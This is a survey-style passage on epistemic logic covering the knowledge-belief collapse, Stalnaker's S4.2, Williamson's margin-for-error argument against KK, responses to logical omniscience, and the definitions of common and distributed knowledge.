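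This is a strange description of someone who thinks Anne's face gave the answer away. Deleting the arrow t→h from R_K fixes it. If the coin had shown tails, Bob would have read Anne's face correctly and known the result. In the new structure he believes at h that the coin shows tails and that he knows this, but he doesn't know it, because R_K still leads from h to itself. However, R_K is no longer symmetric, and axiom 5 fails at h. Bob doesn't know there that the coin shows tails, but he also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because R_K leads from h to t, where he does.

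### How knowledge and belief collapse into each other

It is no accident that repairing certainty broke axiom 5. If knowledge obeys S5, belief obeys KD45, and entailment and certainty both hold, every belief is knowledge:

1. Bφ → BKφ. This is certainty.
2. BKφ → ¬B¬Kφ. This is axiom D for belief, with Kφ in place of φ.
3. K¬Kφ → B¬Kφ. This is entailment, with ¬Kφ in place of φ.
4. ¬B¬Kφ → ¬K¬Kφ. This is the contrapositive of line 3.
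5. ¬K¬Kφ → Kφ. This is the contrapositive of axiom 5 for knowledge.
6. Bφ → Kφ. This follows from lines 1, 2, 4 and 5.

By axiom T, Kφ implies φ, so nobody has a false belief. By entailment, Kφ also implies Bφ, so K and B are equivalent and the structure needs only one relation.

The same result follows from the conditions on the relations. Let w be any world. By D, w R_B v for some world v, so w R_K v by entailment. Let u be any world such that w R_K u. Then v R_K u because R_K is Euclidean, and since w R_B v, it follows by certainty that w R_B u. Every R_K arrow is therefore an R_B arrow. Every R_B arrow is an R_K arrow by entailment, so the two relations are equal.

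Neither proof uses transparency, and the only KD45 axiom they use is D. Aucher (2014), in *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief*, reports Wiebe van der Hoek's 1993 result that all four premises are necessary. For any three of axiom 5, axiom D, entailment and certainty, there is a structure in which those three hold and some belief is not knowledge. Anyone who wants to model false belief can therefore keep any three of the four.

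### Which premise to give up

Giving up axiom D while keeping the other three premises doesn't help much. The proof from the relations still works at every world from which R_B leads to some world, so the agent there believes only what they know. At every other world, the agent believes every formula, including contradictions.

Giving up certainty is more promising. Halpern, in *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* (1996), is most sympathetic to this option because it makes situations easy to model. One starts with the set of worlds consistent with the agent's information and picks out a non-empty subset to which the agent assigns probability 1. The agent knows what is true throughout the full set and believes what is true throughout the subset. The version of Bob's structure with all four R_K arrows is an example. The drawback is that, in any such structure, an agent who believes φ without knowing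 it also believes that they don't know it, by axiom 5 and entailment.

Whether this is a problem depends on what "believe" means. Aucher takes from Lenzen a distinction between weak belief, which is thinking something more probable than not, and strong belief, which is conviction. Certainty is implausible for weak belief, because the holder of a lottery ticket may believe that it will lose without thinking that they know it. But an accessibility relation cannot represent weak belief. In a fair lottery with many tickets, the holder weakly believes of each ticket that it will lose, and is certain that one will win. If an accessibility relation defines B, the holder must also believe the conjunction of all these beliefs, which is a contradiction. Kripke structures represent belief as conviction, and it is hard to make sense of someone who is convinced of φ and also convinced that they don't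 know φ.

In the same paper, Halpern proposes keeping certainty and axiom 5 and weakening entailment. He points out that Lenzen argues for entailment using only facts about the world, such as "it is raining", while the collapse depends on applying it to ¬Kφ, which is about the agent's own knowledge. It is unclear what would justify entailment for beliefs like that, so he restricts it to formulas without K or B. In his semantics, the K inside a belief ranges only over the worlds the agent believes possible. Bob believes only t possible, so he believes that he knows the coin shows tails, and no contradiction follows. But by axiom 5 he also knows that he doesn't know it, although he believes the opposite. Bob would deny this "knowledge", and nothing he does would reveal it. Such knowledge makes more sense for a machine, and Frans Voorbraak, who also limits entailment, wanted a notion of knowledge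 that applies even to a thermostat or a television receiver, which has information but perhaps no beliefs.

Some philosophers doubt for other reasons that knowledge requires belief. *Knowledge Requires Belief* (2019) argues that the answer depends on which of two notions of belief is meant, because the conviction needed for knowledge can differ from the conviction needed for belief as such. That debate concerns hesitant knowers, so it doesn't remove the problem, since Bob has plenty of conviction.

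That leaves axiom 5, negative introspection. Aucher's counterexample is a university professor who is certain that a colleague's seminar is on Thursday when it is on Tuesday. She doesn't know that it is on Thursday, since it isn't. By axiom 5 she would know that she doesn't know this, and since knowledge entails belief, she would also believe that she doesn't know it. But she thinks she does. Nobody would expect her to find her mistake by introspection, because the mistake is about the day of the seminar.

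The textbook chapter *Epistemic Logic* argues against the symmetry of R_K, which T and 5 together imply. In a world where we are brains in a vat with the same experiences as we actually have, we falsely believe that we have hands. We know very little in that world, so the actual world is compatible with everything we know there. But the vat world is not compatible with what we actually know, since we know that we have hands. R_K therefore relates the vat world to the actual world but not the actual world to the vat world. A sceptic who thinks we don't know that we have hands would not accept this argument, but the professor's case requires no such knowledge.

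Defenders of axiom 5 usually have a different kind of agent in mind, such as the databases that Hendricks and Symons mention in *Where's the Bridge?* (2006). An agent that searches its own knowledge base can conclude that it doesn't know whatever is missing from it. This works as long as every entry is true. If an entry is false, the agent doesn't know it, but will find it in a search and wrongly conclude that it knows it. So axiom 5 is reasonable for agents that cannot be mistaken, which is also Aucher's verdict on S5, and wrong for agents that can.

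### Belief as the possibility of knowing

In *On logics of knowledge and belief* (2006), Stalnaker drops axiom 5 and keeps the other premises. Knowledge obeys S4. Belief obeys D, entailment, transparency, certainty and a negative counterpart of transparency, ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* explains the reasoning behind this combination, which is that an agent has direct access to belief, a mental state, but not to the truth on which knowledge depends.

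In this system belief is definable from knowledge:

Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ.

An agent believes φ exactly when, for all they know, they know φ. Lines 1, 2 and 4 of the collapse prove the left-to-right direction without negative introspection, which line 5 used to reach Kφ. For the other direction, suppose the agent does not believe φ. By the negative counterpart of transparency, they know that they don't believe it. Entailment is a law, so they also know that if they don't believe φ, they don't know it. Hence they know that they don't know φ. So ¬Bφ implies K¬Kφ, and by contraposition ¬K¬Kφ implies Bφ.

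With this definition, axiom D for belief turns into a law about knowledge alone:

¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ.

Logicians call it .2, and adding it to S4 gives S4.2. It corresponds to *confluence*, which means that if w R_K v and w R_K u, there is a world x with v R_K x and u R_K x. Aucher credits Lenzen with proving in 1979, well before Stalnaker's paper, that the bridging principles together with S4 and KD45 are equivalent to S4.2 plus the definition of belief. The belief relation can then also be defined from R_K, with w R_B v exactly when v is accessible by R_K from every world that w can reach by R_K. In Bob's repaired structure, R_K leads from h to h and t, and from t only to t. Only t is accessible from both, and his R_B leads to t.

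S4.2 therefore allows false beliefs. It also allows true beliefs that are not knowledge, as in a counterexample that Edmund Gettier published in 1963 to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He concludes that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones owns no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's belief is true and justified but is not knowledge.

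The case needs four worlds, one for each combination of the two facts. From each of the two worlds where Jones owns a Ford, R_K leads to just those two. From each of the other two, it leads to all four. This relation is reflexive, transitive and confluent. In the actual world, Smith believes whatever is true in both Ford worlds, including "Ford or Barcelona". He doesn't know this disjunction, because R_K also leads to the world where Jones owns no Ford and Brown is not in Barcelona.

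S4.2 doesn't require this relation. Stalnaker describes several ways of extending a belief relation to a knowledge relation. The smallest extension adds only an arrow from each world to itself, so an agent knows exactly their true beliefs. In the Gettier case this removes the world where Jones owns no Ford and Brown is elsewhere, so Smith knows that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. The logic of this relation is S4.4, which Franz von Kutschera defended in 1976. Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009), in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, prove that S4.4 is exactly the logic of knowledge understood as true belief, and point out that all weaker logics are also compatible with that reading. The axioms of S4.2 thus allow a distinction between knowledge and lucky true belief but don't require it, so the modeller has to build it into the relation.

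*Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) criticizes Stalnaker's combination, arguing that its principles are plausible only because "know" shifts its meaning between them. In some, it refers to the evidence an agent already has, and in others to what the agent could come to know from evidence that could be obtained. The paper separates the two meanings by adding an operator for what is knowable, and defines belief in terms of knowledge and knowability.

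### A margin for error

Stalnaker accepted axiom 4 (positive introspection, which philosophers call the KK principle) only provisionally. False beliefs refute negative introspection but not KK. Bob's and the professor's mistakes are not counterexamples to KK, because an agent who is mistaken about φ doesn't know φ, and KK only concerns what the agent knows.

The best-known argument against positive introspection comes from Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) and concerns knowledge from inexact observation, such as judging the height of a distant tree by eye. Suppose heights are whole numbers of units, Anne can't tell apart heights that differ by one unit, and the tree is 10 units tall. The worlds are the possible heights, and n R_K m holds when n and m differ by at most 1.

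At 10, Anne has access to 9, 10 and 11, so she knows that the tree is at least 9 units tall. At 9, she has access to 8, so she doesn't know that it is at least 9. Since 9 is accessible from 10, she does not know at 10 that she knows it. She does know that she knows the tree is at least 8 units tall, and each further "she knows that" lowers the bound by another unit. The relation is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, since it leads from 10 to 9 and from 9 to 8 but not from 10 to 8.

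Axiom 5 also fails, even though no false belief is involved. At 10 Anne doesn't know that the tree is at least 10 units tall. But she does know this at 11, which is accessible from 10, so at 10 she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.

The structure alone doesn't refute KK, since a defender of KK can simply reject the relation. Williamson's argument is meant to show that they can't reasonably do so. In terms of this example, its premises are:

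- *Margin for error:* if the tree is exactly n units tall, Anne does not know that it is at least n units tall. For all she can see, it could be a unit shorter.
- *Reflection:* Anne knows that her eyesight has this margin for error.
- *Closure:* Anne knows the logical consequences of what she knows.
- *Starting point:* Anne knows that the tree is at least 1 unit tall.

Adding KK leads to a contradiction. Anne knows that the tree is at least 1 unit tall, so by KK she knows that she knows it. She also knows that if the tree were exactly 1 unit tall, she would not know that it is at least 1. By closure, she knows that it is not exactly 1 unit tall, and hence that it is at least 2. Repeating the step eventually implies that she knows it is at least 11, which is false and so can't be known. Either KK or one of the premises must be false. All four premises hold in the structure of heights, so they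 are consistent with each other, and Williamson rejects KK.

The textbook chapter motivates the margin more generally. On a popular view, an agent knows p only if they couldn't easily have been wrong about p. A traveller who looks at the one real barn in a valley full of fake ones does not know that it is a barn. "Couldn't easily have been wrong" means that p is true at all sufficiently similar worlds. Similarity is not transitive, so two small steps can lead to a world where p is false.

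### Replies in defence of KK

Hintikka's defence of KK predates this argument and relies on a stronger notion of knowledge, in which someone who knows p is committed to holding on to p whatever further information turns up. A world is an epistemic alternative only if the agent still knows there everything they know now. So they know p at every alternative, which is what KKp requires. The structure of heights is not a counterexample, because Anne knows less about the tree being tall at 9 than at 10, and Hintikka would not count 9 as an alternative to 10. But the notion is demanding. Hendricks and Symons mention Kripke's complaint that someone who knew p in this sense would have to dismiss all evidence against p as misleading.

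The textbook chapter sets out another defence, which rejects the margin for error. On this account, an agent knows p if conditions are normal and their internal state indicates p, meaning that p is true in every normal world where they are in that state. Since what holds in all normal worlds doesn't vary from world to world, the state also indicates p in each of those worlds. The state therefore indicates that it indicates p, so KK holds.

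Suppose that the tree looks 10 units tall to Anne, and that under normal conditions her impression is off by at most 1. Then she knows that it is at least 9, and she would know this even if it were exactly 9 and still looked 10. In that case the margin for error principle fails, and this is the main point of disagreement. Williamson thinks that a belief so close to being false is too lucky to be knowledge. The defender thinks that the belief isn't lucky, because normal conditions exclude the shorter tree that would have made it false. The formal argument doesn't specify what makes conditions normal, and a great deal depends on that.

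Denis Bonnay and Paul Égré (2008) keep the non-transitive relation and change the clause for K instead. In their "centered semantics", a K inside another K is evaluated again from the starting world, rather than from the worlds the outer K reaches. At 10, every K in a nested formula ranges over 9, 10 and 11, so Anne knows that she knows that the tree is at least 9 units tall. Aucher presents this as a solution to Williamson's puzzle. The margin for error is still true at every height, but Anne no longer knows it, so the reflection premise fails. The drawback is that whether Anne knows that she knows something no longer depends on what she would know if the tree were 9 units tall, and the ordinary clause gives nested formulas their meaning through that dependence.

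Moeller (2014) argues in *Defeasible Knowledge* that one of Williamson's arguments against KK relies on a closure principle that is incompatible with the fact that new evidence can destroy knowledge. If he is right, this defends KK for ordinary knowers, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to keep Kripke structures, because closure holds in them whatever the accessibility relation.

### What the margin for error does to belief

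Someone who rejects KK also has to reconsider the bridging principles. In the structure of heights, transparency and entailment can't both hold if beliefs are consistent. Neighbouring heights are accessible from each other, so transparency forces them, and therefore all heights, to have the same R_B-accessible worlds. But entailment requires these worlds to lie between 9 and 11 at height 10, and between 19 and 21 at height 20. No world satisfies both conditions, so no world is R_B-accessible from any height, which contradicts D. If we keep entailment and D, Anne can't always know what she believes. Williamson accepts this kind of consequence, since he argues in the same book that people can be in a mental state without being in a position to know it.

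Other non-transitive relations are compatible with Stalnaker's principles. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* proves that if one drops KK from his axioms and keeps the rest, the logic of belief is still exactly KD45. If one instead starts from T, .2 and the definition of belief as ¬K¬Kφ, an agent can believe p and believe q without believing "p and q". In the structure of heights, for example, Anne at 10 "believes" that the tree is at most 10 units tall, because at the accessible height 9 she would know it, and she "believes" that it is at least 10, because at 11 she would know that. She doesn't believe that it is exactly 10, because there is no height at which she would know it. The definition and .2 are enough to yield all of Stalnaker's principles only with KK. Without it, one has to assume the other principles separately to keep KD45 for belief.

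### The shape of the relation under each position

| Position | Laws of knowledge | Shape of R_K | Where R_B leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep negative introspection | S5 | An equivalence relation | With entailment, to some of the worlds in the agent's class, and certainty then fails wherever a belief is not knowledge |
| Hintikka | S4 | Reflexive and transitive | R_K does not settle it |
| Lenzen, Stalnaker | S4.2 | Reflexive, transitive and confluent | To a final class of worlds that R_K never leaves |
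| Von Kutschera | S4.4 | Each world leads to itself and to the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs | To the same worlds as R_K, except possibly the starting world |
| Williamson | T, without 4 or 5 | Reflexive, not transitive | R_K does not settle it |

In S4.2, an agent who is wrong about something is at a world outside the final class, and their R_K leads into the class but not back out. To the agent, everything looks exactly as it would to someone who knows. In S5, R_K is symmetric, so the agent knows the same things whether or not they are in error, and they can never know anything that they would be wrong about when in error.

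## Logical omniscience and the replies to it

Every agent in a Kripke structure knows all logical truths and all logical consequences of what they know, a property epistemic logicians call *logical omniscience*. It follows from axiom K and the rule of generalization, which hold for any choice of accessibility relations. Axioms 4 and 5, by contrast, can be avoided by choosing relations that violate them. Nobody is logically omniscient, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this excessive idealization of human reasoning as the principal complaint against epistemic logic.

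### How the truth clause produces omniscience

A formula φ *follows logically* from a set of formulas Γ if φ is true at every world, in every structure, where all the formulas in Γ are true. The proof of axiom K also works for any such Γ. If agent i knows every formula in Γ at w, then all of them are true at every world accessible to i from w. So φ is true at those worlds too, and i knows φ at w. A logical truth follows from the empty set, so i knows every logical truth.

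Fagin and colleagues illustrate the problem with chess. Let ρ be a very long formula that states the rules, and let ω be "White can force a win". Under rules that limit the length of a game, chess is finite, so either ω or ¬ω follows from ρ. If Anne knows ρ, the rules hold at every world accessible to her, so ω has the same truth value at all of them. She therefore knows whether White can force a win, whereas a real person can know the rules without knowing this.

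Anne's difficulty is a lack of computing power, but Fagin and colleagues point out that people also reason badly or refuse to acknowledge what follows from their own views. Limiting how deeply an agent can nest knowledge operators doesn't solve any of these problems, since ρ and ω are about chess and contain no such operators.

### Four closure properties

Logical omniscience is a family of properties, and a theory can drop some of them without dropping the others.

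| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of valid formulas | If φ is valid, the agent knows φ |
| Closure under known implication | If the agent knows φ and knows φ → ψ, the agent knows ψ |
| Closure under logical equivalence | If the agent knows φ, and φ and ψ are logically equivalent, the agent knows ψ |
| Closure under conjunction | If the agent knows φ and knows ψ, the agent knows φ ∧ ψ |

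In ordinary logic, the first two properties imply the rest. Suppose Anne knows φ, and ψ follows from φ. Then φ → ψ is valid, so she knows it, and by known implication she knows ψ. Closure under equivalence is a special case. If she knows φ and ψ separately, she also knows φ ∧ ψ, because φ → (ψ → (φ ∧ ψ)) is valid and known implication can be applied twice. So anyone who wants Anne to know the rules without knowing their consequences has to give up knowledge of valid formulas or closure under known implication. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven such properties, including that an agent who knows a conjunction knows each of its parts.

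Some philosophers reject closure under known implication even for perfect reasoners. In Fred Dretske's example, a visitor to a zoo sees a zebra and knows that it is one. If it is a zebra, it is not a mule that the zoo has painted with stripes, but the visitor has no evidence against painted mules. No amount of reasoning would supply that evidence, so this problem differs from Anne's.

### Implicit and idealized knowledge

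The simplest reply keeps the semantics but reads K_i φ as saying that φ follows from i's information. Fagin and colleagues use this reading for computer systems. The designer of a system ascribes knowledge to a wire, and nobody expects the wire to compute what it knows or to answer questions about it. All the closure properties remain, but they are harmless on this reading.

Hintikka wanted his logic to apply to people, and he already saw the problem in 1962. He conceded that someone who knows p "may fail to see that p entails q", but replied that the laws of epistemic logic determine which statements are *defensible*. Suppose that q follows from p, and Anne says that she knows p but doesn't know q. She may be honest, but if someone showed her the argument from p to q, it would be unreasonable of her to keep saying that she doesn't know q.

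Jago shows that this doesn't work if it depends on arguments that Anne would accept. Some arguments are too long for any human to follow, and others rely on principles she rejects, yet according to the logic she still knows their conclusions. Conversely, almost anyone would accept that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once, but this isn't a truth of logic, so Hintikka's laws don't imply that everyone knows it. One can repair the definition by calling Anne's statement indefensible whenever a logical proof leads from p to q. But defensibility is then just logical consequence, so it gives no reason to think that knowledge obeys the laws.

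Stalnaker's defence is that the object of knowledge is a set of possible worlds, not a sentence. Necessary truths are all true at every world, so there is only one necessary proposition, and everybody knows it. On this view, a student who seems not to know a theorem knows the proposition but doesn't know that the sentence expresses it. But what a sentence expresses follows from the meanings of its words and how they are put together, so closure implies that a student who knows those also knows what the sentence expresses. Stalnaker also suggests that a person can have several separate belief states and fail to combine them. This is more promising but gives up the single accessibility relation.

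Hector Levesque's 1984 logic has one operator for *implicit* belief, which obeys the usual truth clause, and another for *explicit* belief, which is what the agent actively holds. This distinction shows the limits of the first reply, because explicit knowledge is what matters in many applications. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (2007), Halpern and Pucella mention adversaries in computer security who cannot factor a large number. A logically omniscient adversary would know the factors, because they follow from the number, and any encryption that depends on hiding them would be useless.

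### Awareness

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed that an agent has to be aware of something before having beliefs about it. They published the full version in 1988. An *awareness structure* is a Kripke structure with an extra function for each agent, which gives the set A_i(w) of formulas that agent i is aware of at world w. The operator K_i keeps its usual clause and now stands for implicit knowledge. A new operator X_i stands for explicit knowledge:

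M, w ⊨ X_i φ if and only if M, w ⊨ K_i φ and φ is in A_i(w).

Suppose Anne is walking to the library. She knows that it is Sunday (p) and that if it is Sunday, the library is closed (p → q), but she hasn't concluded that the library is closed. She has also wondered whether it will rain later (r) and doesn't know. Two worlds, w and v, are enough to model this. Both p and q are true at each world, while r is true only at w, the actual world. Anne has access to both worlds from each, and her awareness set at both is {p, p → q, r}.

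| Formula | True at both accessible worlds | In Anne's awareness set | Explicitly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| p → q | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| q | Yes | No | No |
| r | No | Yes | No |

So K_a q is true at w and X_a q is false. Anne's information implies that the library is closed, but she hasn't drawn the conclusion. She also lacks explicit knowledge of r, in this case because her information doesn't settle whether r is true, though she is aware of the question.

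The structure can also represent what others know about Anne's knowledge. Suppose Bob has the same accessibility relation as Anne, and his awareness set contains ¬X_a q. Since X_a q is false at both worlds, Bob explicitly knows that Anne hasn't realized the library is closed.

The structure in the example violates closure under known implication and the other three properties. Anne explicitly knows p but not the equivalent formula ¬¬p. She also doesn't explicitly know the valid formula p ∨ ¬p or the conjunction of p and p → q. None of these three formulas is in her set.

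*Interactive Unawareness Revisited* describes a common restriction on awareness, under which an agent is aware of a formula exactly when she is aware of every basic fact that occurs in it. This restriction makes the library example impossible. Anne is aware of p → q, so she is aware of q, and since she implicitly knows q, she explicitly knows it. Explicit knowledge is therefore again closed under known implication, and also under conjunction. Anne can still fail to know valid formulas, or formulas equivalent to ones she knows, but only when they contain basic facts she has never thought of. This is a good model of someone who has never heard of a product or a disease. It does not help with chess, because anyone who knows the rules already has the vocabulary for "White can force a win".

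One objection is that, without the restriction, A_i(w) can be any set. The modeller can make Anne aware of p ∧ q but not of q ∧ p, and the theory doesn't explain why she would be. Song (2022) avoids this by computing awareness from a stored base of beliefs. Economists have a different worry, which *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (2023) presents as a dialogue. Explicit knowledge affects what people decide, so claims about it can be tested against their behaviour. Claims about implicit knowledge can't be tested this way, which makes it an odd basis for the theory, especially since other models start from explicit knowledge.

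Under Fagin and Halpern's definition, an agent also explicitly knows everything that it implicitly knows and is aware of. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness* (2025) drops this condition. In its logic, explicit knowledge still requires implicit knowledge and awareness, but the two together are not sufficient. Explicit knowledge is therefore not closed under logical implication or equivalence. The logic keeps equivalence relations, however, so it does little to answer objections to S5's introspection principles.

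### Impossible worlds

Hintikka changed his mind about the right reply in a 1975 paper, reprinted as Hintikka (1989), *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*. As Jago reconstructs it, the problem is that four claims are inconsistent:

- An agent knows φ when φ is true at every world accessible to the agent.
- People sometimes know φ without knowing something that follows from φ.
- A sentence is logically true when it is true at every possible world.
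- Every world accessible to an agent is logically possible.

Hintikka rejects the assumption that every epistemically possible world is logically possible. He argues that people can't follow every consequence of what they know, so they have to take seriously some options that "only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions".

An impossible-worlds structure keeps the accessibility relations but adds worlds where the truth clauses don't apply. Each impossible world instead has a list of the formulas true there, which can contain any formulas at all. Agents may have access to impossible worlds, but logicians ignore them when deciding which formulas are valid. We can model Anne's walk to the library by adding an impossible world z whose list contains p and p → q but not q, and giving her access to w and z from w. She knows p and p → q because both are true at w and z, and she doesn't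 know q because it isn't true at z. With suitable lists, all four closure properties fail.

Hintikka wanted his impossible worlds to be subtler than this, and he used Veikko Rantala's *urn models*. These treat a sentence with quantifiers, such as "everyone has a friend", as a series of draws from an urn that contains all the individuals. The urn's contents stay the same in an ordinary world but can change between draws in an urn model. If they change only after the tenth draw, nobody can detect the difference using sentences with ten or fewer nested quantifiers. This gives a principled account of how an impossibility can be hard to notice. But "not", "and" and "or" behave normally in urn models, so agents still know every truth of propositional logic, and Anne still knows that the library is closed.

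Fagin and colleagues describe another kind of irregular world. Each world s has a partner s*, and ¬φ is true at s when φ is not true at s*. Negation is normal at a world that is its own partner. At other worlds, p and ¬p can both be true or both fail to be true. Since p → q abbreviates ¬p ∨ q, it is true wherever p and ¬p are both true, whether or not q is, so closure under known implication fails. The agents still know everything that follows in this weaker logic from what they know. The logic is useful for databases. When the stored facts and the query are both conjunctions of clauses (disjunctions of basic facts and their negations), a program can check in polynomial time whether the query follows in the weaker logic. Every "yes" is also correct in ordinary logic, but some "no" answers are wrong.

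The hardest objection to impossible worlds is that it is difficult to say which ones to allow. In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring points out that if all of them are allowed, agents may be unable to make even the most elementary deductions. Requiring every world to respect the easy steps, for instance that q is true wherever p and p → q are, makes the agents omniscient again, because a long proof is a series of easy steps and a world that respects each step respects the whole proof. Bjerring proves a general version of this result under some standard conditions on the worlds. Jago answers that an imperfect reasoner must miss some easy step, but that it is indeterminate which one. This is plausible for a long proof, but it makes the model vague in the cases where one would want to use it for predictions.

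### Neighbourhood semantics

In the work of Dana Scott and Richard Montague, the accessibility relation disappears. Instead, a structure gives each agent, at each world w, a family N_i(w) of sets of worlds. Each set is a proposition that the agent knows at w. If ‖φ‖ is the set of worlds where φ is true, the clause for knowledge is:

M, w ⊨ K_i φ if and only if ‖φ‖ is in N_i(w).

Every Kripke structure corresponds to a structure of this kind, in which N_i(w) consists of every set that includes all the worlds accessible to i from w. The general definition also allows families that no relation produces, and each closure property becomes a condition on the family. An agent knows all valid formulas if the set W of all worlds is in the family. Knowledge is closed under conjunction if the intersection of any two sets in the family is also in it.

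This makes it possible to represent weak belief, which an accessibility relation could not represent in the lottery example. Let N_i(w) contain every set of worlds with probability above one half. The ticket holder then no longer has to believe a contradiction, because the intersection of two probable sets can be improbable.

Families can also represent Stalnaker's separate belief states. Fagin and Halpern's 1985 paper similarly treats an agent as a "society of minds" with separate clusters of beliefs. Suppose one part of Anne's mind leaves open only the worlds where it is Sunday, and another only the worlds where p → q is true. If she knows whatever is true throughout at least one of these sets, she knows p and she knows p → q. She doesn't know q, because each set contains a world where the library is open. Her knowledge is therefore not closed under known implication or conjunction, but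 she still knows every valid formula and whatever follows from any single thing she knows.

Knowledge in neighbourhood structures is always closed under logical equivalence, since equivalent formulas are true at the same worlds. Fagin and colleagues conclude that these structures "almost" avoid logical omniscience, but the exception is serious. Suppose that ω, "White can force a win", does follow from the rules ρ. Then ρ is equivalent to ρ ∧ ω, so if Anne knows the rules, she knows ρ ∧ ω. She can fail to know ω only by knowing a conjunction without knowing its second half, which is not true of anyone who has just learned to play chess. Valid formulas also all express the same proposition, W, so if Anne knows that it is either Sunday or not Sunday, she knows every truth of logic.

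A theory is *hyperintensional* if it can treat logically equivalent formulas differently. Rossi (2025), in *Modelling the epistemic states of non-ideal agents*, develops hyperintensional accounts of justification, knowledge and epistemic possibility. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) treats logical omniscience as a problem about ignorance, and formulates versions of it for implication, valid formulas and equivalence. In a Kripke structure, if being ignorant about φ means knowing neither φ nor ¬φ, then nobody can be ignorant about a logical truth, however long it is.

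The most direct way to be hyperintensional is to drop worlds from the definition and give each agent a list of known formulas. Fagin and colleagues let the list contain whatever the agent can derive from some starting formulas with a limited set of rules. A student who has never learned to subtract the same quantity from both sides can then know that x + a = b without knowing that x = b − a. None of the closure properties has to hold. But neither lists nor neighbourhoods explain what knowledge is, and Fagin and colleagues remark that both arguably represent knowledge rather than model it.

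### Justification logic

Sergei Artemov's justification logic, which grew out of his work on the logic of mathematical proofs in the 1990s, adds the agent's reasons to the language. In place of K φ it has formulas t:φ, which mean that t is a justification for φ. Justifications combine according to rules, and the most important one is *application*:

s:(φ → ψ) → (t:φ → (s·t):ψ)

If s justifies φ → ψ and t justifies φ, the combination s·t justifies ψ. Suppose Anne's calendar t justifies "it is Sunday", and the library's list of opening hours s justifies "if it is Sunday, the library is closed". Then s·t justifies "the library is closed", though neither s nor t does so alone. Each further inference makes the justification longer, so the formula reflects the effort of reasoning. A justification for the answer about chess would have to encode an entire proof.

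All four closure properties can fail for a given justification, but they return if one asks only whether *some* justification exists. Artemov proved that replacing each K in a theorem of S4 with a suitable justification gives a theorem of his logic, and by application (s·t):q is true whether or not Anne has ever combined s with t. The main limitation here is that the logic describes the justifications available to Anne, so a modeller still has to specify which ones she has put together. Artemov and Roman Kuznets argue that the modeller can use the length of a justification to do this. The formula t:φ is roughly as long as a proof of φ, so an agent who can write it down has done the reasoning, whereas K φ can be short even if every proof of φ is very long.

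The usual models of justification logic, due to Melvin Fitting, are Kripke structures with an added function that specifies which justifications count as evidence for which formulas at each world. The formula t:φ is true at w if φ is true at every accessible world and t counts as evidence for φ at w. This is the clause for explicit knowledge with evidence in place of awareness. Unlike an awareness set, which can be any set of formulas, the evidence function must be closed under application.

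### Which replies keep the accessibility relation

| Reply | Accessibility relation | Closure properties that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit or idealized knowledge | Kept, with the usual truth clause | All four |
| Awareness | Kept, with awareness sets added | None in general; known implication and conjunction if awareness depends only on vocabulary |
| Impossible worlds | Kept, with irregular worlds added | None in general |
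| Neighbourhoods | Replaced by families of sets of worlds | Equivalence |
| Justification logic | Kept in Fitting's models, with evidence added | None for a given justification; all four for "some justification" |

The replies that keep the accessibility relation are more alike than they look. Halpern and Pucella present a proof that for any finite list of formulas, there are both an awareness structure and an impossible-worlds structure in which an agent explicitly knows exactly the formulas on the list. The awareness structure has one world, from which no world is accessible, so the agent implicitly knows every formula and explicit knowledge is just the awareness set. The impossible-worlds structure gives the agent access to a single impossible world where exactly the listed formulas are true. The accessibility relation does not restrict what the agent explicitly knows in either structure.

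Awareness structures and impossible worlds differ in which agents they can model if the agent must have access to at least one world. In an awareness structure that world is a possible one, and whatever the agent explicitly believes is true there, so the agent's explicit beliefs can't contradict each other. Awareness structures can therefore model people who draw too few conclusions, but not people who reason their way into a contradiction. Impossible worlds can model both, if all the accessible worlds are allowed to be impossible.

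*The problem of logical omniscience* (Estrup, 2025) argues that the problem is broader than its usual place in epistemology and logic suggests. Logical omniscience also arises for probability, which awareness structures and impossible-worlds structures treat differently. Halpern and Pucella add probabilities to both. In an awareness structure, equivalent formulas always have the same probability because they are true at the same worlds. An agent who can't see that two formulas are equivalent is therefore still equally confident of both. In an impossible-worlds structure, equivalent formulas can have different probabilities, and the probabilities of φ and ¬φ can add up to more or less than 1.

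## What groups know: shared, common and distributed knowledge

A formula like K_a K_b p describes what one agent knows about another's knowledge, but some facts about knowledge concern a whole group. Fagin and colleagues point out that even if every driver knows that a red light means "stop", a driver with a green light has no reason to feel safe unless she also knows that the others know the rule. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis argued that a convention like this requires *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows the rule, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

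A group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact if its members' combined information implies it, even if no member knows it. In the case with three suspects, suppose that one detective has ruled out the gardener and another has ruled out the butler. Neither knows who did it, but their combined information implies that it was the cook.

### Union, chains and intersection

Let G be a group of agents. The formula E_G φ ("everyone in G knows φ") is short for the conjunction of K_i φ for all i in G. E_Gᵏ φ is short for φ preceded by k copies of E_G, so E_G² φ is E_G E_G φ. C_G φ ("φ is common knowledge in G") is true at a world if E_Gᵏ φ is true there for every k ≥ 1. D_G φ means that φ is distributed knowledge in G. The subscript is unnecessary when G contains all the agents.

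All three operators have the same truth clause as K_i, but each uses a different relation built from those of the members.

| Operator | Relation | φ has to be true at |
|---|---|---|
| E_G | The union of the members' relations | Every world that at least one member considers possible |
| C_G | Chains of one or more steps along the union | Every world that such a chain reaches |
| D_G | The intersection of the members' relations | Every world that all members consider possible |

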